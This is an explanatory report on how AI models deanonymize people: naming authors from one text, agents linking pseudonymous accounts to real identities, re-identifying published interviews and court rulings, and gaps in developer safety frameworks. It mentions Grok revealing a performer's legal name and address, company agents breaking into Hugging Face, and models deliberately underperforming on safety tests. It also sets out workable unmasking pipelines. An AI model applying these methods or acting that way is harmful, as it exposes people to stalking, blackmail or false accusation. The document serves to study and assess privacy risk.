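A wrong inference can also harm people who posted nothing. To locate one user in Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview searched for a surname from a tribute to the user's grandmother, and at least one of them searched family history records. This led them to the family's metropolitan area, but their answers were 87 to 95 kilometres from where the user lived. A stalker who trusted those answers would have looked among the homes of the user's relatives, or of strangers with the same surname.

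## Can a model name an author from one piece of writing?

Inferring a home city or an occupation narrows down who wrote a text, and the newest frontier models can sometimes name the writer. In a November 2026 study, the best of them identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 unpublished conference reviews, given one review at a time. The models almost always fail to name writers they have little information about.

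### Style and subject matter

Stylometry relies on choices that writers make without much thought. "Since" and "because" are nearly interchangeable, but people use them in different proportions. Narayanan (2012) explains in *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* that comparing those proportions usually gives less than one bit of information about the writer, but many such markers together make a profile. The modern field began in the early 1960s, when the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace worked out who had written the disputed *Federalist* papers, essays that argued for the US Constitution.

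The candidate writers for those essays all wrote about the same subject, so subject matter did little to tell them apart. In other cases, it is often a stronger clue than style. Perhaps a few hundred people could write an expert essay on Byzantine coinage, for example. But subject matter helps only if the writer sticks to it. If someone writes a cooking blog under their own name and posts anonymously about politics, their style can still link the two, though the topics are little help.

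The task is also easier when the model gets a list of candidates. With five names to choose from, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and the model only has to decide which candidate fits best. Without a list, it has to produce the right name from what it learned in training, and it may have learned nothing about that person.

### A hundred thousand blogs

*On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) reported what was for years the largest test. It used 100,000 blogs, while earlier work had distinguished about 300 authors. The researchers treated three posts from a blog as anonymous and used a specialised classifier to find the blog they came from. They designed the classifier to ignore subject matter.

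The classifier's first guess was right 20% of the time, compared with 0.001% for random guessing. The right blog was among its top 20 guesses 35% of the time. Answering only when confident raised its precision to over 80%, and it still identified about 10% of the authors. Its first guess was right about 7.5% of the time when it had only one post to work from.

A harder test used about 2,000 pairs of blogs, each pair written by the same person. The classifier had to match one blog to the other, and accuracy fell to about 12%, even though it had a whole blog to use instead of three posts. Some of what looks like personal style therefore comes from the setting, such as how formal the blog is.

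In *Cracking Double-Blind Review* (2022), Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues later attributed up to 73% of research papers correctly among as many as 2,000 authors. Their classifier also used the names in the bibliography, which helps a lot because researchers tend to cite themselves. Both systems needed labelled writing from every candidate.

### 125 words from an unpublished column

SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) reports that Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had noticed o3's skill with photographs, posted on 17 April 2026 that Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, could recognise her unpublished writing. Piper gives a full account in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Given 125 words of her draft column about a television series, Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini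 guessed Scott Alexander, both widely read bloggers.

A political column by a prolific columnist is fairly easy to attribute. Piper also tried a school progress report, a film review, a fantasy novel and a 15-year-old college application essay. Opus 4.7 identified the author each time, though it needed about 500 words of the novel. A friend got the same answer for the column on another computer, which makes it unlikely that the model got the name from Piper's account details.

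Other people got mixed results. The columnist Megan McArdle, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), found that Opus 4.7 needed 1,441 words of one unpublished novel and 1,132 of another to name the author. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that a model named the author from part of a 2019 book, but the model may have memorised that book.

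*Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the model reliably named Stevens, a self-described very minor internet personality. A day later, Stevens's success rate had dropped from about 90% to 15%. Some people who tried the same text got other names. A follow-up post, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, reports that the later Opus 4.8 never succeeded.

These reports don't give a success rate, because people are more likely to post about a test that worked. Account settings can also distort a test's results. One reader of The Argument found that the model kept naming Alexander and Yglesias as the author of Piper's text, then noticed that both were on a list of writers in the reader's saved preferences. After the reader deleted the list, the model named Piper every time.

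Some people suspected that the model was just favouring a few well-known writers. Järviniemi (2026), in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, gave it a single sentence in Finnish 30 times. It answered Kaj Sotala, a better-known Finnish blogger, 23 times, and Järviniemi (sometimes with the wrong first name) only four times. The odds rule from the previous section predicts this result. If two people are equally likely to write a sentence in that style, the better guess is whoever has published more. A model that guesses this way will do very well when famous writers test it, but badly on less well-known writers with similar styles.

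Piper's tests on friends' writing fit this pattern. Opus 4.7 couldn't identify friends who had published little, but it often named other people from the same social circle, including Piper. Still, a habit of answering "Piper" can't explain why the model correctly identified McArdle as the author of McArdle's fiction.

### 18,677 texts and no list of candidates

Settling this question required a test with many writers, a count of the failures, and texts the models couldn't have seen. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, with 18,677 texts. Each model had to name the author of a single text without web search, a candidate list or writing samples.

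Most of the texts were 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote in 2020 for ICML, a machine-learning conference. The conference never published these reviews or the reviewers' names. One of the study's authors, who had co-chaired the conference's programme, ran this part of the study alone so that the co-authors never saw the reviews. The table shows the percentage of texts that Anthropic's two strongest models in the study attributed to the right author.

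| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% | 49% |
| Private reviews lent by six researchers | 398 | 56% | 41% |
| New papers on language processing (any co-author counts) | 90 | 46% | 43% |
| New Reddit comments (username) | 1,258 | 31% | 17% |

On the ICML reviews, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. The scoring for these reviews counted names with small differences, such as a missing middle name, as correct. When names had to match exactly, Fable 5.2 scored 50%.

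Memorisation of the texts themselves can't explain the results on the private reviews. The papers and Reddit comments all date from after the release of Opus 5.5 in September 2026, so that model can't have seen them either. Fable 5.2 came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting the public texts. Its stated training cutoff is June 2026, but developers sometimes use newer text in the later stages of training, so it could have seen them. The Opus 5.5 results are therefore safer to rely on for public writing.

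The study's most quoted Reddit figure, 69%, is Fable 5.2's accuracy for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year. Its accuracy was 13% for people with 1 to 50 posts and 2% for those with none. Accuracy also varied by forum, from 79% in a C++ programming forum to 13% in an anthropology forum. Desai and colleagues suggest this may be because developers train more heavily on programming forums to improve their models' coding.

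Fable 5.2 also did better on longer stories. It named the author for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words, although each group had only about 30 stories.

### Familiarity and reasoning effort

Developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers couldn't count how much of each person's writing a model had seen. Instead, they gave the model only a name or username and asked it to rate how familiar the name was, from 0 to 3. The ratings strongly predicted whether the model could identify the person's writing. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and none by people it rated 0. Opus 5.5 identified 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, but none of the 91 stories by authors it rated as unfamiliar.

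The familiarity rating also predicted identification better than how much people posted. When we compare a Reddit account that Opus 5.5 identified with one it didn't, the identified account had the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time and more recent posts 78% of the time.

The researchers tested how much additional reasoning before answering helped models identify who wrote 442 Reddit comments. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated very familiar, accuracy was 88% at the lowest reasoning setting and 89% at the highest. For accounts it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%. For accounts it didn't know, accuracy reached only 8% even at the highest setting. The "a little familiar" group had only about 20 accounts, so the size of its gain is uncertain, but Opus 5.5 improved in much the same way. Other research has also found that reasoning helps models recall rare facts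 more than common ones.

Familiarity may also explain some of the confusion in April. When the researchers ran Fable 5.2 five times on the same Reddit comments, its overall accuracy barely changed, but it gave the same name all five times for only a third of the comments. For the most familiar users, it was right in all five runs 93% of the time. For a minor blogger like Stevens, the answer would probably change from one run to the next.

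### How far to trust a confident answer

Each model also gave its confidence in each answer. On the public texts, about a quarter of Fable 5.2's answers had a confidence of at least 25%, and 87% of those were right, which accounted for roughly four-fifths of all its correct answers. At a precision of 80%, the 2012 classifier kept only half of its correct answers. Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers were both wrong and given with a confidence of 80% or more, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

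How far a user can rely on the strongest model's confident answers depends on whose texts the user has, though Desai and colleagues conclude that those answers are reliable. Based on the figures above, Fable 5.2 gave a confident wrong answer for about 4.5% of the texts whose authors it failed to identify. Suppose someone ran it on 10,000 anonymous posts, only 100 of which had an author it could identify. It would confidently name the right author for about 80 of those posts, but at the same error rate it would confidently name the wrong person for about 440 others. Precision would then be about 15%, not 87%. A stricter threshold would remove many of these mistakes, but also some correct answers.

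### Searching a pool of texts

A model that is given candidate authors can compare texts instead of recalling a person, so it can identify people who don't appear in its training data. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Lirui Zhang and Huishuai Zhang, 2026) describes a system that takes one anonymous review and looks for others by the same person. It first discards the least similar texts. A language model then compares the rest in small groups, and the best matches from each group go on to the next round.

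The researchers tested this on anonymous reviews from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, with pools of about 27,000 to 75,000 reviews. The system's five best matches included another review by the same person 28% of the time, and its 20 best did so 44% of the time. Picking 20 reviews at random would succeed 0.13% of the time. But only the reviewers could confirm a match, and nine volunteers supplied 25 test cases. Because the 44% rests on 11 successes in those 25 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 63%.

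The system did much better with blogs. In a pool of 15,000 posts by 1,500 people, its 20 best matches included another post by the same blogger 94% of the time. Each person had nine other posts in the pool, though, and bloggers often return to the same subjects.

These results link texts to each other without naming anyone. A searcher would still need a signed text by the same author.

News articles were harder to attribute. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Boyang Zhang and Yang Zhang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 numerical measurements of style along with the articles. To check whether a particular journalist had written an article, the agent compared it with up to 500 of that journalist's earlier pieces. It scored 0.83 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Half of the test articles were by that journalist, so answering "yes" every time would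 have scored 0.67.

When the agent had no particular suspect, its first guess was right 7.8% of the time if it could search a prepared database of journalists and their articles, and never right without the database. The main problem was finding candidates. Using web search and its own knowledge, the agent put the true author on a list of 20 only 1.2% of the time. Fable 5.2 is much better at this step for writers who are familiar to it. The comparison is loose because editors smooth out the style of news articles and GPT-4.1 is an old model.

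### How much comes from topic and community?

A model could do well in many of these tests by knowing who works on what. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models five possible authors for a paper and only its title and abstract, which contain little personal style. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, ranked the right author first 42% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. The paper describes the model as nearly four times as good as twenty graduate researchers, who were right 11% of the time, but they are a poor baseline because they did worse than chance.

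The researchers also used the model's stated probabilities to make a shortlist of the fewest candidates whose probabilities added up to at least 50%. They then varied how similar the four wrong candidates were to the right one. The last column of the table shows how often a random shortlist of the same length would include the author.

| Wrong candidates | Average length of shortlist | Shortlist included the author | Random shortlist |
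|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fields | 1.8 | 84% | 36% |
| Same field | 2.0 | 62% | 39% |
| Same field, closer match | 2.8 | 51% | 56% |

The model did no better than chance with the closest matches, so most of its success in this test came from linking a paper's subject to the person who studies it.

Desai and colleagues tested the same question on 34 new papers. They asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who worked on each paper's problem. Given five keywords, it named one of the paper's authors for 4 papers, and given the title and abstract, it did so for 18. When it had the full text and had to say who wrote it, it succeeded for 26. So the model can often name an author from its knowledge of the field, but the full text helps. Not all of that improvement comes from style, because the full text also includes the paper's methods and citations.

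Some reviewers revealed their identity by citing their own work. In a separate set of 1,559 published journal reviews, 106 contained such citations, most of which included the reviewer's name. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of these reviews, compared with 17% of the others, so the 106 reviews account for about a quarter of its correct answers.

Knowing an author's community further reduces the number of possible authors. Even without a candidate list, a model can infer that a review of a machine-learning paper almost certainly comes from a machine-learning researcher. Picking one of ICML's 3,342 reviewers takes about 12 bits of information, compared with 33 to pick one person from everyone in the world. The Reddit test was easier for a similar reason, because many of the users were already active in the forums the comments came from. It is closer to the 2012 test that matched posts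 to their own blog than to the harder one that matched two different blogs. Someone who opens a new account to write about a new subject would probably be harder to identify than one would expect from the 69% figure.

The models' explanations usually mention both style and content. For one signed review in a journal from the *Nature* family, Fable 5.2 cited the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist view about income and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native grammar. As with photographs, the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Piper found that Opus 4.7 often gave nonsensical reasons for correct guesses. Desai and colleagues checked thousands of factual claims in such explanations and found that 96% had outside support, but this doesn't show that the model relied on those claims.

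There is better evidence that models store something like a profile of a writer. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, given only the username and the forum. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written them. It named the imitated user 45% of the time when it knew the user and had identified them from real comments, and never when neither was true. Such a profile probably includes a person's favourite subjects as well as their style, and a model can apply it to unpublished text.

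### Who is exposed?

Mills argues in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that the alarm over Opus 4.7 is exaggerated for ordinary people. Models' failures to identify unknown authors support this. Fable 5.2 identified every story by authors with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of those by authors with no profile there. Opus 5.5 identified 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior of the six researchers who lent their private reviews, and 23% of those by the other four.

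The people at risk have a lot of public writing under one name, but they aren't necessarily famous. Few people outside machine learning would recognise the names of most ICML reviewers, and someone who posts 500 times a year in a programming forum may be known only to its regulars. The group at risk is also growing. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. Deleting old posts won't remove what existing models have already learned, and Desai and colleagues found that having an AI rewrite the text gives only partial protection.

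People who have published little face a different risk, that a model will name someone close to them instead. If a company pasted in an anonymous complaint, the model might name the author's better-known colleague, who would then have to deny writing it.

When the author is a Reddit user, the right answer in these tests is a username. If the account has never revealed its owner's real name, someone would still have to work out who the owner is.

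## Can models link a pseudonymous account to a person?

Models can often find the person behind a pseudonymous account if that person has posted details of their life that also appear in public records. In a February 2026 study, an AI agent identified two-thirds of 338 users of a technology forum for a few dollars each. Models succeed much less often with people who reveal less or who barely appear in public records. Most people in these tests were probably easier to find than average.

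### Facts instead of style

Desai and colleagues gave models one text and asked them to name its author from memory, without web search. Linking an account to a person instead relies mainly on comparing what the account's owner has said about themselves with other records. Suppose an anonymous poster mentions working as a vet in Tromsø, studying in Edinburgh and playing in a brass band. A clinic's staff page might list the job and the degree next to a name, and the band's website might include the same name.

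This puts different people at risk. Someone who has never published under their own name can still be identifiable if an employer or a club has written about them. Disguising their writing style wouldn't help much, since the facts in their posts stay the same.

### Searching the open web

To score such a test, Lermen and colleagues needed accounts whose owners they already knew. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and other details that pointed directly to the owner. It kept institutions, interests and even the names of colleagues. An AI agent, a model that can run searches and decide what to look up next, then tried to identify each person on the open web.

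The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, a precision of 90%, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, which works out to $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. Of 25 people who posted in academic forums, it identified 13 correctly and gave wrong names for five. Of 36 people who had asked for comments on their CVs, it identified nine correctly and gave a wrong name for one. Lermen and colleagues suggest that the CV group was harder because many of its members talked about software engineering in general terms, without mentioning employers or projects that would distinguish them.

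Open-web tests are realistic but hard to learn from, because nobody can tell how much the search engine contributed to the result. The researchers therefore also built a system that matches people between two fixed collections of profiles. In four stages, it extracts identifying details from posts, searches for candidates with similar details, reasons about the best candidates to check the match, and calibrates its confidence so that it can abstain when that confidence is low.

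### From a LinkedIn page to an account

The main test of this system worked in the opposite direction, starting with a known person and looking for their pseudonymous account, as a stalker or a suspicious employer might. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners' accounts among about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts.

At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. Without the reasoning stage, it found 4.4%, and an adaptation of the 2008 Netflix method found 0.1%.

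The comparison with 0.1% makes the progress look larger than it is, because the Netflix method was built for tables of film ratings and here was applied to a checklist of skills, employers and cities. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, made a fairer comparison using the Netflix data itself. They gave AI agents a few of a subscriber's ratings, with errors added, and asked them to find that subscriber among 1,000. On this tabular data, the models were only sometimes better than the Netflix method, which dates from 2008. With eight ratings, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 99% of the time and the older method 98–99%. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and the older method 56–60%, while an agent using Anthropic's Claude 4.5 averaged 53%.

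The 45.1% figure is also less reliable than it looks. At 99% precision, only about four names can be wrong alongside 445 right ones, so a few confident mistakes can move the cut-off a long way. In their results on pool size, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% for what seems to be the same system, pool and precision. Their two figures for 90% precision, 54.2% and 55.2%, nearly agree and are safer to use.

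### When people reveal less

Few people link their accounts openly, so the researchers created larger tests by splitting each Reddit user's posts into two artificial accounts and asking the system to match them. The table compares these tests with the LinkedIn test.

| Test | People sought | Candidate pool | Found at 90% precision | Found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
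| Reddit history split by date | 5,000 | 10,000 | about two-thirds | about a third |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

The film test used people who had posted both in Reddit's largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. The system used only their opinions of films, and nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. Recall was much higher for users with more shared films. At 99% precision, the system found 1.2% of users with one shared film and 17.0% of those with ten or more. The researchers excluded users with no shared films, so the rate for all users of these forums would be lower than the test's 2.8%.

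For the other Reddit test, the researchers divided each user's comments into an earlier and a later part and discarded a year's worth in between. This resembles someone abandoning an account and later opening a new one. The Decoder reports that the system matched the two parts for about two-thirds of users, compared with under 1% for the older method. But every user had written at least 200 comments over three years or more, which gave the system plenty of material. The users also had no reason to behave differently in the later part, whereas someone who opens a new account to get away from the old one might avoid their usual forums and stop mentioning their town.

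### Larger pools of accounts

Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with different numbers of candidate accounts. Recall fell by 13 percentage points as the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000.

| Candidate accounts | Found at 90% precision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | measured |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | measured |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | measured |
| 1 million | 45.1% | extrapolated |
| 100 million | 27.4% | extrapolated |

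(The 45.1% for a million accounts matches the earlier figure for 99% precision only by coincidence.)

The extrapolated rows come from fitting a straight line to the measured results:

recall in % = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of accounts),

so each tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine points. Nobody has tested whether the line stays straight. The forecasting method of Rocher and colleagues, described in the first section, was typically off by 10 points for a pool ten times larger than the sample, so a real test with a million accounts could easily give 35% or 55%. The split Reddit histories give an extrapolated 35% for a million candidates, from only three pool sizes, and Lermen and colleagues ask readers to allow large margins of error.

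In all of these results, everyone the system looked for had a match in the pool. A real searcher often won't know whether the person is there. The researchers estimate that even if only one search in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system would find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. That estimate probably means the system raised no false alarms among the roughly 5,000 people without a match, but 5,000 people are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 in 2,000. At that rate, the system would produce about 55 wrong names for every right one.

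### Published interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing names and some other details. This let researchers test models on people who really were anonymous. In 125 of the interviews, an AI interviewer asked scientists to describe a recent project.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected interviews with 24 scientists who seemed to be describing published work. A widely available model with web search matched six of the interviews to specific publications, and Li confirmed the matches by comparing the two. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Existing safeguards did not prevent the matching. A match to a paper with several authors does not show which of them was interviewed, but some of the six publications were theses, which have only one author.

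Lermen and colleagues used an agent to try to identify the scientists in 33 of the interviews. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. Ko and colleagues identified six scientists, as Li did, but can't tell whether they are the same six because neither team has published names. None of the teams had a list of interviewees to check their identifications against.

Nine is 27% of 33 but only 7% of all 125 scientists, and the rate for other workers is lower. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) applied Li's method to all 1,250 interviews and traced 53 (4.2%) to one person or a small group. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used a stricter test. The model confidently named someone for 72 interviews in the first searches, but when the search was repeated, a name counted only if it came up in at least three of four runs. Only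 42 of the 72 passed, and a different approach added one more, for a total of 43 (3.4%). A name given confidently in one search often failed to recur, and even a name that comes up every time could be wrong.

Li told Anthropic about the problem a day after the release and suggested taking the interviews down. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had told the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. Some of the scientists had criticised their colleagues or admitted doubting their own technical skills, which they might not have done under their own names.

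Ko and colleagues also tested two other kinds of record. From the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006, they chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An agent identified the people behind ten of them, and public evidence supported each match. They also gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, and it correctly named one member. The group had at most 12 people, but the agent had no list of them and had to search the open web. Ko and colleagues say that such cases show linking can happen, but not how often it would happen in practice.

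### Were the test users easy targets?

The main objection to the Hacker News results is that people who link their account to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to stay anonymous. They have probably mentioned their employer and home town more freely than someone who is, and deleting the link afterwards doesn't change that.

Wen and Li's results suggest that the share of people a model can identify depends heavily on who is tested. Because nobody could confirm the matches in the real interviews, they also created 822 artificial ones, each based on a real person who had answered questions publicly on Reddit and linked to a web page. The five best of the 15 model set-ups they tested named 47–48% of these people, compared with 3.4% in the real interviews. The two tests used different models, but much of the gap is probably because everyone in the artificial set had a public page with relevant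 facts on it. Wen and Li warn against reading their figures as the risk to the general population.

Even within that group, accuracy varied by occupation. When only confident answers are counted, the models correctly named professors 51% of the time on average and actors 6%. Wen and Li say this is because a professor's employer, field and publications are all publicly indexed and together fit one person, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast.

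Lermen and colleagues accept that their measured recall is probably higher than it would be for ordinary users. They argue that the rate of wrong names should still be similar, because a system that abstains when uncertain should not guess more often when a target is harder to identify. They therefore concentrate on results with very few wrong names.

Wen and Li's figures can be used to check this reply. When models were confident, 90% of the names they gave for professors were right, but only 48% of those for actors. Combined with the success rates, these figures imply about six wrong names per 100 interviews for both groups. The rate of wrong names therefore carried over to actors, the harder group, as Lermen and colleagues expected. Precision fell because models gave far fewer right names for actors.

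The same thing could happen on Hacker News. The open-web agent gave 25 wrong names for 338 people. If only 5% of a more careful group were findable, the agent would name about 17 of 338 correctly and still give 25 wrong names, so its precision would fall from 90% to 40%.

Memorisation could also explain the high scores, since Hacker News and Reddit are probably in most models' training data. Lermen and colleagues point out that more reasoning raised recall in the LinkedIn test from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision, which suggests that the models weren't relying only on memory. Wen and Li tested memory more directly by switching off web search, and three open-weight models still named 15–28% of the people in the artificial interviews. Memory therefore accounts for a substantial part of the ability, at least for people with some public presence.

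There is little systematic evidence about people who are actively hiding, because testing models on them would expose them. CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* describes one case from early 2026, in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, revealed the legal name and address of an adult performer who had used a stage name since 2012. The performer said the legal name had not been public before. It is unclear whether Grok inferred the name from scattered clues or found it written down somewhere.

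### Anonymised court rulings

The best-known negative result comes from Switzerland, where courts remove names from rulings before publishing them. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) ran language models on 7,673 rulings from 2019, working with the country's Federal Supreme Court, which could check the answers. The models identified one person. The researchers tried GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, only on the 50 rulings for which other models had made the most plausible guesses, and it kept answering that the person's name was not in the text.

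GPT-4 could match rulings to people when it was given relevant news articles. For seven rulings, the researchers had already identified the person by comparing the ruling with newspaper reports, a slow job that they could not automate. They put about 1,700 news articles into a searchable collection, and a program gave GPT-4 the passages most similar to each ruling. GPT-4 identified five of the seven people, though it gave the full name only once, and it missed the two that humans had found easiest to identify.

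Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was minimal in most cases for now. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cites their study for the view that the risk is low in well-anonymised Swiss cases. The result now offers little reassurance, because the models of 2023 could not search for the newspaper reports. In Wen and Li's tests, models identified the right person 91% of the time once a web search had returned a page with that person's name. Finding the page was the hard part, and current agents can at least try to do it.

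Court rulings may still be harder to link to a person than forum posts. Court staff choose which details to remove from a ruling, whereas forum users often don't consider how their remarks could identify them when combined. Many cases also get no newspaper coverage, so a search would find no report to match with the ruling.

Older work had already shown that some court rulings can be de-anonymised without a language model. Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements* describes a University of Zurich project that collected 122,218 Supreme Court decisions. According to Nyffenegger and colleagues, what appears to be the same project identified companies by using the names of medicines to link rulings to public databases. That technique works only for a narrow group of cases, so the headline is too sweeping.

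### The price of an investigation

Even a low success rate can be worthwhile at these prices. At Li's cost of under $0.50 per attempt, trying all 1,250 interviews once would cost less than $625. If this identified the same 43 people that Wen and Li found, the cost would be about $15 per person identified. A searcher with no particular target, such as a scammer looking for anyone to blackmail, could accept a success rate of 3%. The low price is little help to someone who wants to unmask one particular critic if that critic is among the other 97%.

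Daniel Paleka, a co-author of the study by Lermen and colleagues, told CyberScoop that some basic steps, such as checking everything a person has posted for signs of where they live or work, now take a model about five seconds and cost pennies.

A newer study, *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), compares that price with what professional investigators charge. It asked an agent intrusive questions about volunteers' family, relationships and location. The agent did as well as the investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, puts the cost at $16 for the agent and nearly $300 for the investigators.

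The agent started from a named person, so this study shows how much a searcher could learn after linking an account to a name, not whether the agent could make that link. The agent also wrote full dossiers, at about $100 each, and 89 volunteers read their own. According to 爱范儿, they rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. One volunteer's dossier revealed an affair, which the agent had inferred from the overlapping dates of two relationships.

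## Which of these abilities do developers and governments already test?

Anthropic has tested whether AI models can identify where photographs were taken, find people's homes from their posts and link accounts belonging to the same person. But neither its formal safety policy nor OpenAI's has a category for these abilities. Most of the two companies' other published privacy-related tests measure whether a model refuses a request or leaks data, not what it could infer.

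### The risks that formal frameworks track

In a frontier safety framework, a developer publishes which abilities it considers most dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI measures these abilities at every release the framework covers. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing danger, which means it needs safeguards before release, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, which means it needs safeguards during development.

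OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability closely enough to follow the risk.
- The harm could be severe, which means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it on the same scale or at the same cost with tools like those of 2021.
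- The harm is immediate or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

A model that unmasks anonymous accounts could meet several of these criteria. Researchers can measure the ability, a published name is hard to take back, and doing it for a few dollars per person is new. The severity criterion is harder to meet. A stalker may kill someone the model helps to find, but OpenAI's threshold is thousands of victims, so the harm would have to come from large-scale use, such as a government identifying its critics.

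A second list covers risks that OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track. It includes nuclear and radiological weapons and four abilities that would make a model harder to control, such as deliberately doing badly on safety tests. Privacy, surveillance and re-identification are on neither list. OpenAI says its other safety work deals with many harms that don't meet the framework's criteria.

OpenAI was still using the April 2025 framework in late 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, applied it to a new model, and the company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, uses the same three areas. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. The planned changes concern how OpenAI monitors, aligns and contains its own models, and the announcement doesn't mention surveillance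 by users.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds in its July version. A model crosses one of them if it can do any of the following:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage
- replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of that kind
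- carry out sabotage, from a position of trust, that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself

Anthropic describes severity in words rather than numbers, as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which is vaguer than OpenAI's threshold. A state that used models to watch its whole population might meet Anthropic's threshold, but a stalker clearly wouldn't. The policy mentions personal privacy as a reason to redact a published report, but not as something a model might threaten. Anthropic leaves non-catastrophic risks to its usage policy and its research on social effects.

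The list of thresholds changes over time. Anthropic added one for AI research in October 2024 and another for weapons in March 2025. It then rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised it four times by July.

A company may also test an ability for which it has set no threshold. The July policy has no threshold for hacking, but Anthropic tests it extensively. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names four hacking evaluations in the summary alone.

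### What a threshold sets in motion

Formally tracking an ability can lead a developer to restrict work on a model, as OpenAI's tracking of hacking shows. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It then began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to any work involving the model. Many training and testing jobs stayed paused until they met the new rules.

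The company had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It did this partly because of the threshold and partly because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

Neither framework would require a similar response if a model became able to find the right house from a holiday photograph. The developer could decide whether and when to add safeguards.

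Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish its evidence on each of the four risks with formal thresholds, describe its safeguards and discuss whether its models have crossed those thresholds. It has to explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, which lets outsiders ask why surveillance isn't among them.

### Refusing a request and being unable to fulfil it

System cards describe two kinds of test that are easy to confuse. Refusal tests check whether a model complies with a forbidden request, and capability tests measure how well it does a task when it tries.

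A model that looks safe because it usually refuses can still be dangerous if its answers are accurate. In the photograph test by Luo and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o rarely answered but was usually very close to the right answer when it did. A developer that measured only refusals would have learned little about what the model could do for someone who got past them.

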